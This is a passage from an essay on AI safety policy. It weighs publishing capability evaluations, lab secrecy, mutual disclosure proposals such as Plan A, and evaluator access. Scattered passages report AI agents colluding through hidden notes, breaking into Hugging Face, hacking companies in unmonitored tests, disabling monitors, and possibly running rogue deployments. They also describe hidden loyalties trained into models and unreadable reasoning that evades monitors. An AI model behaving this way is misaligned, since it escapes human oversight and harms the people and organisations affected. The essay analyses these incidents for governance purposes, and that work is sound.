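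The general calculation is short. Let *V* be the true value of publishing, and let each group's estimate be *V* plus a random error that is independent of the others. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is at most *x*, a group wrongly judges a harmful publication to be good with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). With *N* groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, *p* is about 16%, and the chance of publication grows as follows:

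| Groups able to publish | Chance that at least one publishes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The outcome depends on the group with the highest estimate of the value of publishing, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high, even when no group is selfish or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone by discussing the evidence, deferring to a group's judgement, or raising their own standard for acting. One version of the model assumes that the values of possible initiatives are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. In that version, two groups do best if each acts only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four groups the threshold rises to 1. The optimist in the example should have stayed silent, because an estimate of +0.3 is below both thresholds.

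The same mathematics applies in reverse when any member of a group can veto a good initiative, because the most pessimistic member then decides. Conjecture's rule that every member of a project must agree to publication has this effect. If five members judge independently, with the same errors as before, and publication would be worth +1, there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks it. An organisation that wants to avoid both mistakes would do better to take a majority vote or average its members' estimates than to require unanimity.

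People in AI safety read the same essays and talk to one another, so their errors are not independent. A lone optimist is therefore less likely, but a majority's view is also weaker evidence, because its members may share a mistake.

### Whether publication would defy a consensus

Christiano agreed that small groups should not act against a consensus about risk, but he believed that most safety researchers favoured sharing. He thought most effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, might favour it too, although he expected them to be among the most sceptical.

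Ajeya Cotra, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, ran a survey that gave this belief some support (Cotra 2023, *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study*). She designed it to test for the unilateralist's curse by asking whether a majority of informed people would stop Open Philanthropy's plan to pay for better measurements of language models. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy researchers and people from MIRI.

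Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were supporters: 11 were as confident as they ever get about disputed questions of AI strategy, and 14 only leaned towards support. Another 17 people did not answer, but even if all of them had been opposed, supporters would still have been a majority, at 25 of 47, or 53%. A biased sample could still account for the majority, since Cotra chose the respondents herself and worked for a major funder of their field.

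The question also made the case for sharing harder to argue, because it was about measuring useful abilities in general, which may attract investment. Jonathan Uesato, one of the respondents, was even more confident that tests of dangerous capabilities would do good, because they focus more on safety and are less directly aligned with advancing capabilities overall. ARC Evals' work was closer to those tests.

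Soares replied too, five years after putting his name to MIRI's nondisclosure policy. He doubted that anyone had a workable plan for when dangerous capabilities arrived. He expected developers either to optimise against their own tools for inspecting models, and so cause a catastrophe anyway, or to realise that they were in deep trouble and slow down drastically. In the second case they would need a different route to advanced technology, perhaps by emulating human brains. He therefore wanted people to start work at once on hard limits for current methods, and on alternatives that would not have to compete with the largest models.

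Yet Cotra records Soares's overall view as "No idea". Soares accepted that people probably need some visibility into what models can do, and thought that measurement could help if done well but do harm if done poorly. His objection is a good reason to doubt that measurement is enough, but a weaker reason not to publish, because limits on capabilities would also depend on someone measuring those capabilities.

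Open Philanthropy went ahead with the programme, announcing it in November 2023 in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023). It expected to give between $0.3 million and $3 million to each project that built a benchmark (a standard set of tests) for agents, and it excluded projects to construct more capable agents. But a member of its staff acknowledged in a webinar that people who build a benchmark often put some effort into a capable agent as well, to show accurately what existing models can do. The call has since closed, and the organisation is now called Coefficient Giving.

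A group that published measurements in 2023 was therefore probably not defying its peers, but it could not have used the same survey to justify releasing a much better scaffold.

### Competing on dangerous capabilities

Publishing scores, unlike publishing other findings, risks encouraging companies to build the capabilities being tested. A commenter on Christiano's essay, who otherwise agreed that people need to understand capabilities, worried that AI companies would compete to do best on ARC Evals' tests to show that they had the most capable model. A high score on a test of whether a system can replicate itself would then help advertise the model, which would give engineers a reason to train for it.

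The commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models tested. Suppose one company's model completes tasks A and B, and another's completes A and C. The evaluator would report that A, B and C had each been completed by at least one current model, without naming either company. A government would learn roughly what it needs to set policy, while neither company could boast. ARC Evals replied that its report, which gave the number of agents that completed each task, already made models harder to compare.

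This remedy has drawbacks. The combined result describes a model that does not exist, since no model in the example can do both B and C. It also hides the information outsiders need to check whether a company has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. METR has since chosen to publish time horizons for individual models, and investors and companies do treat them as a contest. But checks on individual companies have been among the clearest benefits of METR's work, so using the combined format to prevent boasting would have meant losing a good deal.

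It is also uncertain whether rivals become more reckless when they can see one another's progress. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models competitors who trade safety against performance, and compares public with private knowledge of their capabilities. The result depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. Public knowledge is the most dangerous when a small lead matters a lot. Private knowledge is worse at intermediate levels, and the race is safe either way when leads matter very little. An evaluator who withholds scores to calm a race is therefore assuming that the race is highly decisive.

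### What secrecy costs safety researchers

Auto-GPT surprised many safety researchers, which suggests that rules against sharing can leave the wrong people uninformed. Engineers at a large AI company learn about agents from their own work and from colleagues. An independent safety researcher depends much more on published research, and without it may spend a year on a method suited to outdated systems. Wasil and colleagues add that secrecy can shut out people who would have found flaws in a system or worked out where it is dangerous.

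MIRI expected withholding its research to have substantial drawbacks for MIRI itself. Recruiting and judging new researchers, getting useful criticism from outside, and showing donors that its work deserved support would all be harder. Other people might also spend time rediscovering results that MIRI already had. Staff feel the relief of working in private immediately, but the drawbacks build up slowly and are hard to notice for people who hear little from outside.

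Selective sharing avoids part of the problem. An evaluator can publish the tasks and keep its best agent private, so other researchers can test their own models while builders get no working scaffold. Conjecture's "private" level lets separate safety groups exchange findings. But both methods favour people the holders already know, and the researchers most likely to be surprised are probably those without such contacts.

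### Safety and commercial advantage

A company that withholds its methods to reduce risk may leave out the same details as one that wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Wasil and colleagues say a wider gap between the leading developers and the rest could improve safety, because a leader under less pressure can spend longer on precautions. They acknowledge that this works only if the leaders are fairly responsible. A leader interested only in profit would want the same gap but could use the extra time for something other than precautions.

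A company's motive for withholding is easier to see when it gives something up by doing so. Anthropic gave up possible revenue by keeping Claude private in 2022, which is fairly good evidence that it cared about the effect on the field. Keeping a training method secret while selling the resulting model is weak evidence of either motive. Anthropic also redacted evidence from METR's assessment of how far AI is accelerating the company's own research. Those redactions are weak evidence of either motive too, but METR's investigators had seen the redacted evidence, so people outside the company could weigh it even though the public could not.

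Companies sometimes have a commercial reason to publish, since papers attract investors and talented researchers. To preserve some of that benefit when findings are withheld, Wasil and colleagues suggest storing sensitive results in time-stamped private repositories, so that researchers can later prove they had them first. They also want each lab to have a board, including members of its safety and security teams, that reviews the catastrophic risks of a release. This would at least keep the decision away from the people who sell the model.

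## The case for mutual disclosure among developers

When outsiders cannot tell why a company keeps its methods secret, they usually cannot tell how capable its best agents are either. Some people in AI safety think this is dangerous in itself, because a few companies could build very powerful agents before anyone else knew. They want binding rules that require all developers to share their research with one another, and perhaps with everyone. Like Christiano, they want the public to understand what AI can do. They also want to prevent any small group from gaining power over everyone else.

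### How secrecy could concentrate power

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, described the risk of a company building artificial general intelligence (AGI) without telling the public. By AGI he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that a leading company typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected this gap to grow once AI could do much of the research, because a project would then need fewer people and its leaders would fear that disclosure would bring a public backlash, faster competition and government intervention.

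A few dozen employees would have to judge whether the newest system was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Kokotajlo expects even badly intentioned leaders to inform the president. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

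He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is safe. If the system does what they want, they will have unprecedented power and could use it to take over the government. Even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to hold on to power, for example because they feared a trial for reckless decisions they had made.

A lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast. Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart, with progress measured by how much useful research their AI systems can do. If that amount doubles every year, the leader's systems do about 19% more than its rival's. If AI speeds up the research until the amount doubles every month, the leader's systems do eight times as much. Ajeya Cotra writes in a note to *Total research transparency would be nice* that on a steep enough curve, a small initial lead can quickly become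 an overwhelming advantage. The size of the advantage depends on how long the fast growth lasts, and a shortage of computing power could end it early.

A developer could also gain power through models that other people rely on. A model has a hidden loyalty if its developer has secretly trained it to favour a particular person or group. It might work normally for years and act on that loyalty only in a crisis. Developers have to train some values into a model anyway, so they can hide a loyalty just by not publishing that part of the training. Cotra worries that governments and militaries could come to depend on such models, and thinks open training records would make hidden loyalties much harder to insert.

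The incidents of 2026 support a more modest claim, that outsiders know little about how companies run their models internally. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports a briefing in which Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that companies had run internal models without important safeguards. OpenAI's agents had passed notes to one another for months before they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that ran without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. These were failures of control rather than attempts by executives to seize power, but they happened inside companies and out of public view, where Kokotajlo expected trouble.

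### Would openness make the race worse?

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity because he expected announcements to spur rivals on, and feared that whoever took the fewest precautions would win. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union.

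He had also thought too simply about openness, assuming a company had to either release everything, including weights, or stay silent. He had hoped to keep AGI away from bad people by helping good people build it first, but came to believe that good people would also be tempted to abuse that much power.

Kokotajlo's proposals leave the weights secret. Once a company's models reached certain scores, it would publish its best internal models' scores on every capability of interest and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to those models. It would also publish its safety case, a written argument that its work is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it without prior approval. Kokotajlo estimates that 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower would go into checking safety cases and studying the models, although the same few people would still make the decisions.

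A commenter on the essay objected that American companies probably do not spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure could teach them a good deal, including which lines of research work. They could also raise money more easily by pointing to a rival's results, and could use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. The commenter thought more sharing might speed up the whole field.

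Another commenter replied that these are good reasons for a company not to disclose alone, but that evaluating a rule for all companies means asking whether companies spend more on safety when their rivals are further behind, and whether that matters more than what governments and outside scientists could do with the information. The commenter thought that investors and people in the industry basically know what is happening already, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it.

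The first commenter had some sympathy with this, but argued that information would ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones. If careful companies also tend to guard their secrets best, a disclosure rule could instead send information from them to the reckless ones.

How much the field speeds up depends on what companies disclose. Access to the internal model would help a rival much more than scores or a safety case, because the rival could distill the model from its outputs alone. Limiting how much each researcher can use the model and having people check a sample of the transcripts would reduce that risk.

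The second commenter's distinction also matters to researchers outside the companies. A researcher who publishes a better scaffold gives it to every developer but doesn't get to see their research in return, so the case for mutual disclosure is hardly a reason to publish it.

### Plan A

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), combines research transparency with arms control. It is written as a scenario running to 2040. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo said the plan's first principle is to buy time, so that AI improves every year without an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. The second is total research transparency. According to Axios, the group also wants to spread power across more companies and countries.

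Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A*. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, which both countries' auditors can inspect.
3. Developers, governments and the public can see the research that goes on there. If one country dislikes something, the two discuss it and may agree to ban it.
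4. Both countries set the same ceiling on what AI may be able to do, and raise it together. Existing companies go on training and selling models below the ceiling.

In the scenario, the ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most talented humans, and AI systems at that level spend years working on alignment.

Cotra describes the openness in the third step as truly radical. Roughly, everyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment an AI researcher can run. Members of the public would buy computing time in the same data centres that the companies use.

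#### What would stay secret

Model weights would stay secret even from the researchers who train the model, since nobody could view them directly. Customer data and much of the training data would also stay closed.

One safeguard is a cap of about one megabyte a second on all data leaving a research data centre, with a public copy of everything that leaves. Alexander writes that stealing the weights over the network would take decades. But at a megabyte a second, two terabytes of weights could be stolen in 23 days. For a model of that size, security would depend much more on detecting the theft than on the cap.

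Keeping the training data closed also weakens the protection against hidden loyalties, because a developer could use that data to train a loyalty into the model. US and Chinese monitors would track each step of training, but independent scientists might have to look for the loyalty by experimenting on the finished model.

#### What openness would change

Under Plan A, companies would have less reason to pursue some dangerous research. Each company has an incentive to develop models that reason in an internal code people cannot read, sometimes called neuralese, because such models might perform better and a rival may already be working on them. Monitors would then lose the readable reasoning they currently depend on, as METR found at Anthropic. Under the plan, rivals would notice this research at once and could copy the result, so the company would give up some safety for an advantage it could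 not keep. The plan would be less effective at discouraging research into advantages that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks, and companies could keep racing to build those.

Even with openness, someone would still have to decide what to ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, discusses an example set in 2031. A Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice. The technique could be worth a great deal of money, but safety cases rely on studying a model before its release, and a model that keeps learning could gain new abilities afterwards.

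According to the critique, the plan has no procedure for resolving such a conflict between governments. This seems a serious omission, because a government that expects to gain from a technique can refuse to ban it even if everyone understands the danger. Alexander himself thinks the deal might collapse if the two countries move too slowly. He cites the nuclear treaties START and New START, which lasted a few decades before New START was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026.

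Published algorithms would also help anyone running a covert project on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed. For this reason, the AI Futures Project considered two versions of the plan with greater secrecy. In one, only researchers, redacted reports and the weights of models for public use could leave the secure area. In the other, researchers and auditors would stay on site and could not send any information out.

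The paper's very rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency, 47% with redacted reports and 14% with everyone confined. It still recommends full transparency, on the grounds that badly informed regulation is more worrying than covert projects. If these guesses are about right, redaction would add little secrecy and remove much of the public scrutiny.

### What evaluators can see now

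METR's May 2026 Frontier Risk Report is a good test of how much outsiders can learn without a mutual disclosure deal among developers. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down.

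In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra, who ran the process, explains that it required METR to decide in advance what argument it wanted to make about risk, then write questions to fit. Each question had to be obviously connected to misalignment. METR could ask whether a company's models reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said no. It could not ask them to describe their training in detail, which might have revealed a danger nobody had thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

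Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact anything they had shared. For months, only a very small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to more people, many new considerations came up. In METR's earlier test of Anthropic's monitors, the group consisted of one employee, who hid the progress of the work from his manager for three weeks.

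METR still reached a conclusion about all four companies, and needed fewer caveats than in its previous projects. Evaluators with limited access can therefore answer a well-chosen question. Cotra's complaint is mostly about the questions METR did not know to ask, and nobody can tell from the finished report how much those would have mattered.

Cotra also expects full transparency to make rules easier to enforce. Many companies have said they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' chains of thought, but this commitment is too vague for an auditor to check against a list. If outsiders could watch the training, they could argue about each case as it arose. Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies would be especially good at this, since they have the most relevant expertise and the best incentives to speak up.

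She acknowledges that someone would have to force the world's most powerful companies to wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the US would have to give up much of its lead over China. Another large part of that lead comes from the US advantage in computing power, which Plan A would probably shrink too. Alexander thinks China might agree because it is behind and would welcome an enforced tie, but the US is ahead, which is a reason to doubt that Washington would agree. Cotra expects countries to end up with a more limited system based on outside auditors, and METR is trying to develop one.

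### Who decides what evaluators publish

Auditors can inform the public only as far as companies let them publish. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR estimated that the model had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 42 minutes. It concluded that, if trends held, over the next six months OpenAI's agents were unlikely to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive on their own outside human control.

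This conclusion relied partly on assurances from OpenAI. For example, OpenAI told METR that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had not verified them. Readers can therefore tell which parts of the argument depend on OpenAI, but not what OpenAI would have refused to approve.

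OpenAI also had some control over what METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published in August 2026 about their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators changed the report's emphasis and tone after the company commented on it. They said that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions.

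In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Both companies offered to let evaluators work inside them with employee-level access. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied in a letter that evaluators would need freedom to publish, contact with the company's board and protection from retaliation, and that each company should admit several evaluators with different specialities.

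However, two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another source, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said that the information a company most wants to protect can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk.

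Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on 5 October, according to the sources, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say publicly when the cuts were large.

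OpenAI's answer describes a better arrangement than METR accepted in 2025, because readers who know about a large cut can lower their trust in the report accordingly. Anthropic reasonably argues that newcomers make more mistakes, but it could correct those by commenting on a draft, without a right to block it. New firms are also the most likely to give in, because they need the access and have little reputation to lose.

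Companies can also deny auditors all access to a model, in which case being free to publish helps them little. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not be able to test new models from either company. It was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month.

### Telling rivals, auditors or the public

If a company discovers that its agents can switch off the software that monitors them and tells its rivals, those rivals can check their own monitors the same day. They also know enough to judge whether the company's repair is adequate, and they would be glad to report a competitor for doing something reckless. But the details might help them build stronger agents, and the companies might all play down a shared problem because they would prefer to avoid industry-wide regulation. Rivals may cooperate to a limited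 extent without a treaty. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes one such attempt.

A company risks less by disclosing an agent's failure to an auditor than to a competing developer, and the auditor can examine the failure in detail. A good auditor could confirm the repair and tell a regulator about it without publishing instructions for disabling the agent's monitors. But only a few people see the evidence, and everyone else has to trust their judgement. Companies also worry that auditors will take what they learn to their next employer.

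Publication would reach legislators, courts and independent scientists without anyone having to choose the right experts in advance. It would also reach people who want to disable monitors. The AI Futures Project acknowledges another drawback, which is that a company that must publish everything may avoid research that could make it look bad. Such a company might never run a test that would expose a failure.

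A company that can choose its audience could immediately tell rivals and auditors that its monitors had failed, and wait to tell the public until it had repaired them. Under Plan A, the public could see the failure as soon as the company's own researchers did.

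## Does faster progress on agents now mean slower progress later?

A developer that explains how to improve an agent makes better agents arrive sooner, whether it tells a rival, an auditor or the public. Christiano expects later progress to be slower as a result. This clawback would return some of the lost time when models are powerful and time to prepare is most valuable. In 2023 he guessed that about half of the lost time would be returned, but that guess depended on agents getting little investment, and they now get a great deal.

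### How an agent overhang builds up

Christiano started from a possible mismatch in spending. Companies were putting billions of dollars into larger language models in 2023. If they put only millions into agents, and agents turned out to matter a lot for what AI can do, a small further investment could produce a large gain. He called this "dry tinder". It would catch fire roughly as follows:

1. Developers release stronger models, but few people work on turning them into agents. Cheap improvements, such as a clearer prompt or a way to recover from errors, stay undiscovered.
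2. The models become good enough for agents to make money, and companies put hundreds of engineers to work on them.
3. The engineers find most of the cheap improvements within months. They apply them all to models much stronger than the ones in the first step, so agents go from weak to powerful with little warning.

If researchers had published half of those improvements during the first step, agents would have been better early on and the later jump would have been smaller. Governments and safety researchers would also have had some time with the intermediate agents.

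Suppose publishing a fix makes agents as good on 1 March as they would otherwise have been on 2 March. If a company would have found the same fix a year later, then agents after that date are no better than they would have been without publication, and the one-day lead is gone. But the company's engineers can now spend their time on something else. If this lets them reach their next improvement half a day sooner, half a day of the lead remains.

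### Overhangs in chips and in training

A hardware overhang could build up during a pause. Suppose governments stop large training runs for three years, and in that time chip makers release three new generations, each providing four times as much computing per dollar as the last. The same budget then buys 64 times as much computing. A company would still need months to train a new model with it, but could run more copies of an existing model almost immediately. A commenter on Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts essay *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips for training and only about eight to run. On those figures, the training chips could run 1,250 copies.

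There can also be unused gains in post-training, which is everything a developer does to a model after the initial training on text. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful strategies more likely. Anyone with access to a model can look for a better prompt, but only someone who holds the weights can train it this way.

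Publishing a scaffold uses up some of the agent overhang but barely affects the other two overhangs. A suite of automatically graded tasks can also help a developer improve a model in post-training. If a jump in capabilities is coming from reinforcement learning or idle chips, publishing better prompts early will do little to shrink it.

### The arithmetic of clawback

Let *r* be the share of a day's acceleration that comes back later, and let *v* be the value of a later day, counted in days now. Someone who speeds up progress by one day loses a day now and gets back *r* days worth *v* each, so the net value is

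*rv* − 1.

Christiano guessed that *r* is 0.5 for work on agents, and that for technical safety research a day when AI systems are very powerful is worth about two days now. The net value is then 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. He was sympathetic to values of *r* anywhere from 0 to 0.9, which makes a large difference:

| *r* | Net value if *v* = 2 | *v* needed to break even |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | no value is high enough |
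| 0.1 | −0.8 | 10 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.75 | +0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | 1.11 |

The last column is 1/*r*. At every value in the table, the total time before dangerous AI still shrinks by 1 − *r* days. Even when *r* is 0.9, it shrinks by a tenth of a day. Acceleration can therefore be worthwhile only if *v* is above 1.

Christiano thought extra time would be more valuable later, for two reasons. He expected far more technical work on risk once systems became risky, because researchers could study failures in the laboratory and work on systems close to the ones they feared. He also expected governments to respond mainly to what AI can do. For policy, he thought an extra day in 2023 was much better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. If *v* is 4, his guess for *r* implies that a day of acceleration would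 bring a net gain of one day.

Christiano did not find it very plausible that most useful policy research comes from altruistic people who would work equally hard in any year, because both the amount and the quality of policy research had risen as AI improved. If it is true, *v* is close to 1 for policy, and acceleration loses time at every *r* in his range.

AI systems will eventually do a large part of the safety research, which raises *v* but lowers *r* by the same factor, so *rv* stays the same. If AI triples the amount of research done in a day, a later day is worth three times as much to safety researchers, and *v* triples. Capabilities researchers also become three times as fast, so a missing improvement that would have held them up for half a day now holds them up for a sixth of a day, and *r* falls to a third of its previous value.

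Someone unsure about *r* can use its average if *r* and *v* are unrelated. If *r* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9, the average is 0.45 and the net value with *v* = 2 is −0.1. Christiano's range as a whole is therefore consistent with a net value near zero, and he was accordingly ambivalent about speeding up agents.

### Why *r* depends on how neglected the field is

*r* must average zero across all kinds of progress. If everyone in the field did everything a day earlier, dangerous AI would arrive a day earlier and none of that time would be regained. So if *r* is positive for some kinds of progress, it must be negative for others. Christiano thought it was probably above zero for all software progress, and well below zero for improvements in the quantity and quality of computing hardware.

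Suppose software and hardware contribute equally to progress, and *r* is 0.5 for software. Then *r* must be −0.5 for hardware, which means that accelerating hardware by a day brings dangerous AI forward by a day and a half. This is plausible when a company learns to make better chips, because that adds to what everyone can do afterwards. If the company instead buys up existing chips, it gets a boost now but has to wait for new factories before it can get another, so some of the time gained is lost later.

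Neglected fields have a higher *r* because they have more room to grow. Ten people working on agents can become a thousand within a year or two, and the thousand would soon have found whatever the ten published. A field that already employs most of the suitable people can't grow a hundredfold, so no later influx of researchers will offset an early gain.

Christiano made a similar argument about AI as a whole. He thinks the risk today would be lower if a larger research community had trained GPT-4 in 2012, for $250 million and on more computers, each less powerful. AI would already be using much more of the world's hardware, so further growth would be harder to achieve and easier to regulate. But he was more doubtful about acceleration in 2023, and thought it was bad on balance, because society was by then investing much more in adapting to existing AI.

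### Agents are no longer neglected

By this logic, *r* should have fallen as money moved into agents. For an early 2026 newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people about reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workplaces where models practise tasks. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program with hundreds of tasks, each with its own grader. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

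Actual spending may have been much lower. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investment firm's analysis, estimates that Anthropic pays outside suppliers tens of millions of dollars a year for coding and computer-use environments, and projects growth of three to five times into 2026. If the starting figure was $50 million, spending would reach $150–250 million. This estimate and the higher figure can both be right, since a company may discuss a budget that it doesn't spend, and may also build environments itself. Chinese developers also buy environments. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data suppliers, though nobody has separated out the share for environments.

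Environments usually cost less to build than to train on. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and one company estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of computing to train on each task. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to reach about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the figure for 2025, though only some of that goes to agents. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning that teaches models to complete tasks.

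Customers are paying for the results of agent research. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes coding agents as possibly the most important technology of the moment and a strong contributor to Anthropic's growth. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

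The gap between spending billions on models and millions on agents, if it was ever that wide, has closed. Developers now train their main models to be agents. For coding agents, the most heavily funded kind, *r* is probably close to zero and could be negative.

If *r* is 0.1, a later day has to be worth ten days now for acceleration to break even. The value of a later day relative to a day now, *v*, has probably fallen too. In 2023 the valuable days were still to come, but by late 2026 safety researchers can already study powerful agents and governments are reacting to them. If a day now is worth nearly as much as a later day, *v* is close to 1, and no realistic *r* is high enough for acceleration to break even.

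Some kinds of agent work are still neglected. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Easy improvements may well remain there, and *r* would be higher for them. Each new model also makes it possible to try new things, but with so many engineers looking, the profitable ones probably don't stay untried for long.

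There is not much idle hardware. Second Thoughts reports that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, but that demand from agents has still outpaced it, and rents for four-year-old chips have started to rise sharply. Under these conditions, a new scaffold that needs ten times as much computing could not spread to everyone at once. The shortage does not rule out a jump in capabilities inside one company, though, because a developer could reassign chips from its customers to its own agents.

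The discussion above is about the value of speeding up progress by a whole day. A single published improvement may speed it up by far less when thousands of people are already working on the same problem.

### Does progress build on itself?

Some people think *r* was never positive, because early success attracts the money and talent for further success. Christiano disagreed. He thought that both analysis on paper and the previous ten years of AI were evidence against this view, though he did not consider the matter completely straightforward.

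Stein-Perlman lists several such feedback loops. Better AI tools speed up research, products bring in revenue that pays for larger training runs, users generate data, and researchers prefer to work at the leading companies. Another loop may slow progress, because frightening capabilities may lead to regulation or make companies more careful. He thinks the loops speed up progress on balance.

Practice also matters, because a company will do better with a very large training run if it did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. The same is presumably true of agents. An engineer who spent 2024 reading failed runs knows what to build in 2025, and more money can't give that experience to someone who starts in 2025. Christiano accepted that progress depends partly on work that has to be done in sequence over time, which is a reason for *r* to be below 1 even in a neglected field.

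The effect is largest when agents do AI research themselves. If a published improvement makes research permanently 1% faster, and a dangerous system is otherwise 300 days away, the system arrives about three days sooner. If the improvement looked like one day's progress when it was published, *r* would be −2.

METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times for that estimate. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further, but it warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Even at the bottom of the range, progress on research agents already feeds into later progress, which makes a positive *r* hard to defend for these agents.

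### Whether other technologies catch up after a delay

Speeding up a technology should have the opposite effect to slowing it down, so if a field that loses a day later makes up half of it, a field that gains a day should later lose about half of that gain. Stein-Perlman describes two simple possibilities for a company that stops doing larger training runs and then resumes. It might catch up to where it would have been (*r* = 1), or continue at the old rate from where it stopped (*r* = 0). He expects the truth to be somewhere in between, but does not know where.

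In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for such catch-up in several hundred graphs of progress in other technologies, taken from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies. He looked for cases where a clear trend paused for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, and rapid growth then returned the technology to the old trend because some important input had kept improving. He found no good example.

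The land speed record came closest. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and significant progress resumed only in 1963. In the meantime, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. That year a jet-powered car set the record for the first time, beginning two years of extremely rapid gains that stopped just short of the old trend.

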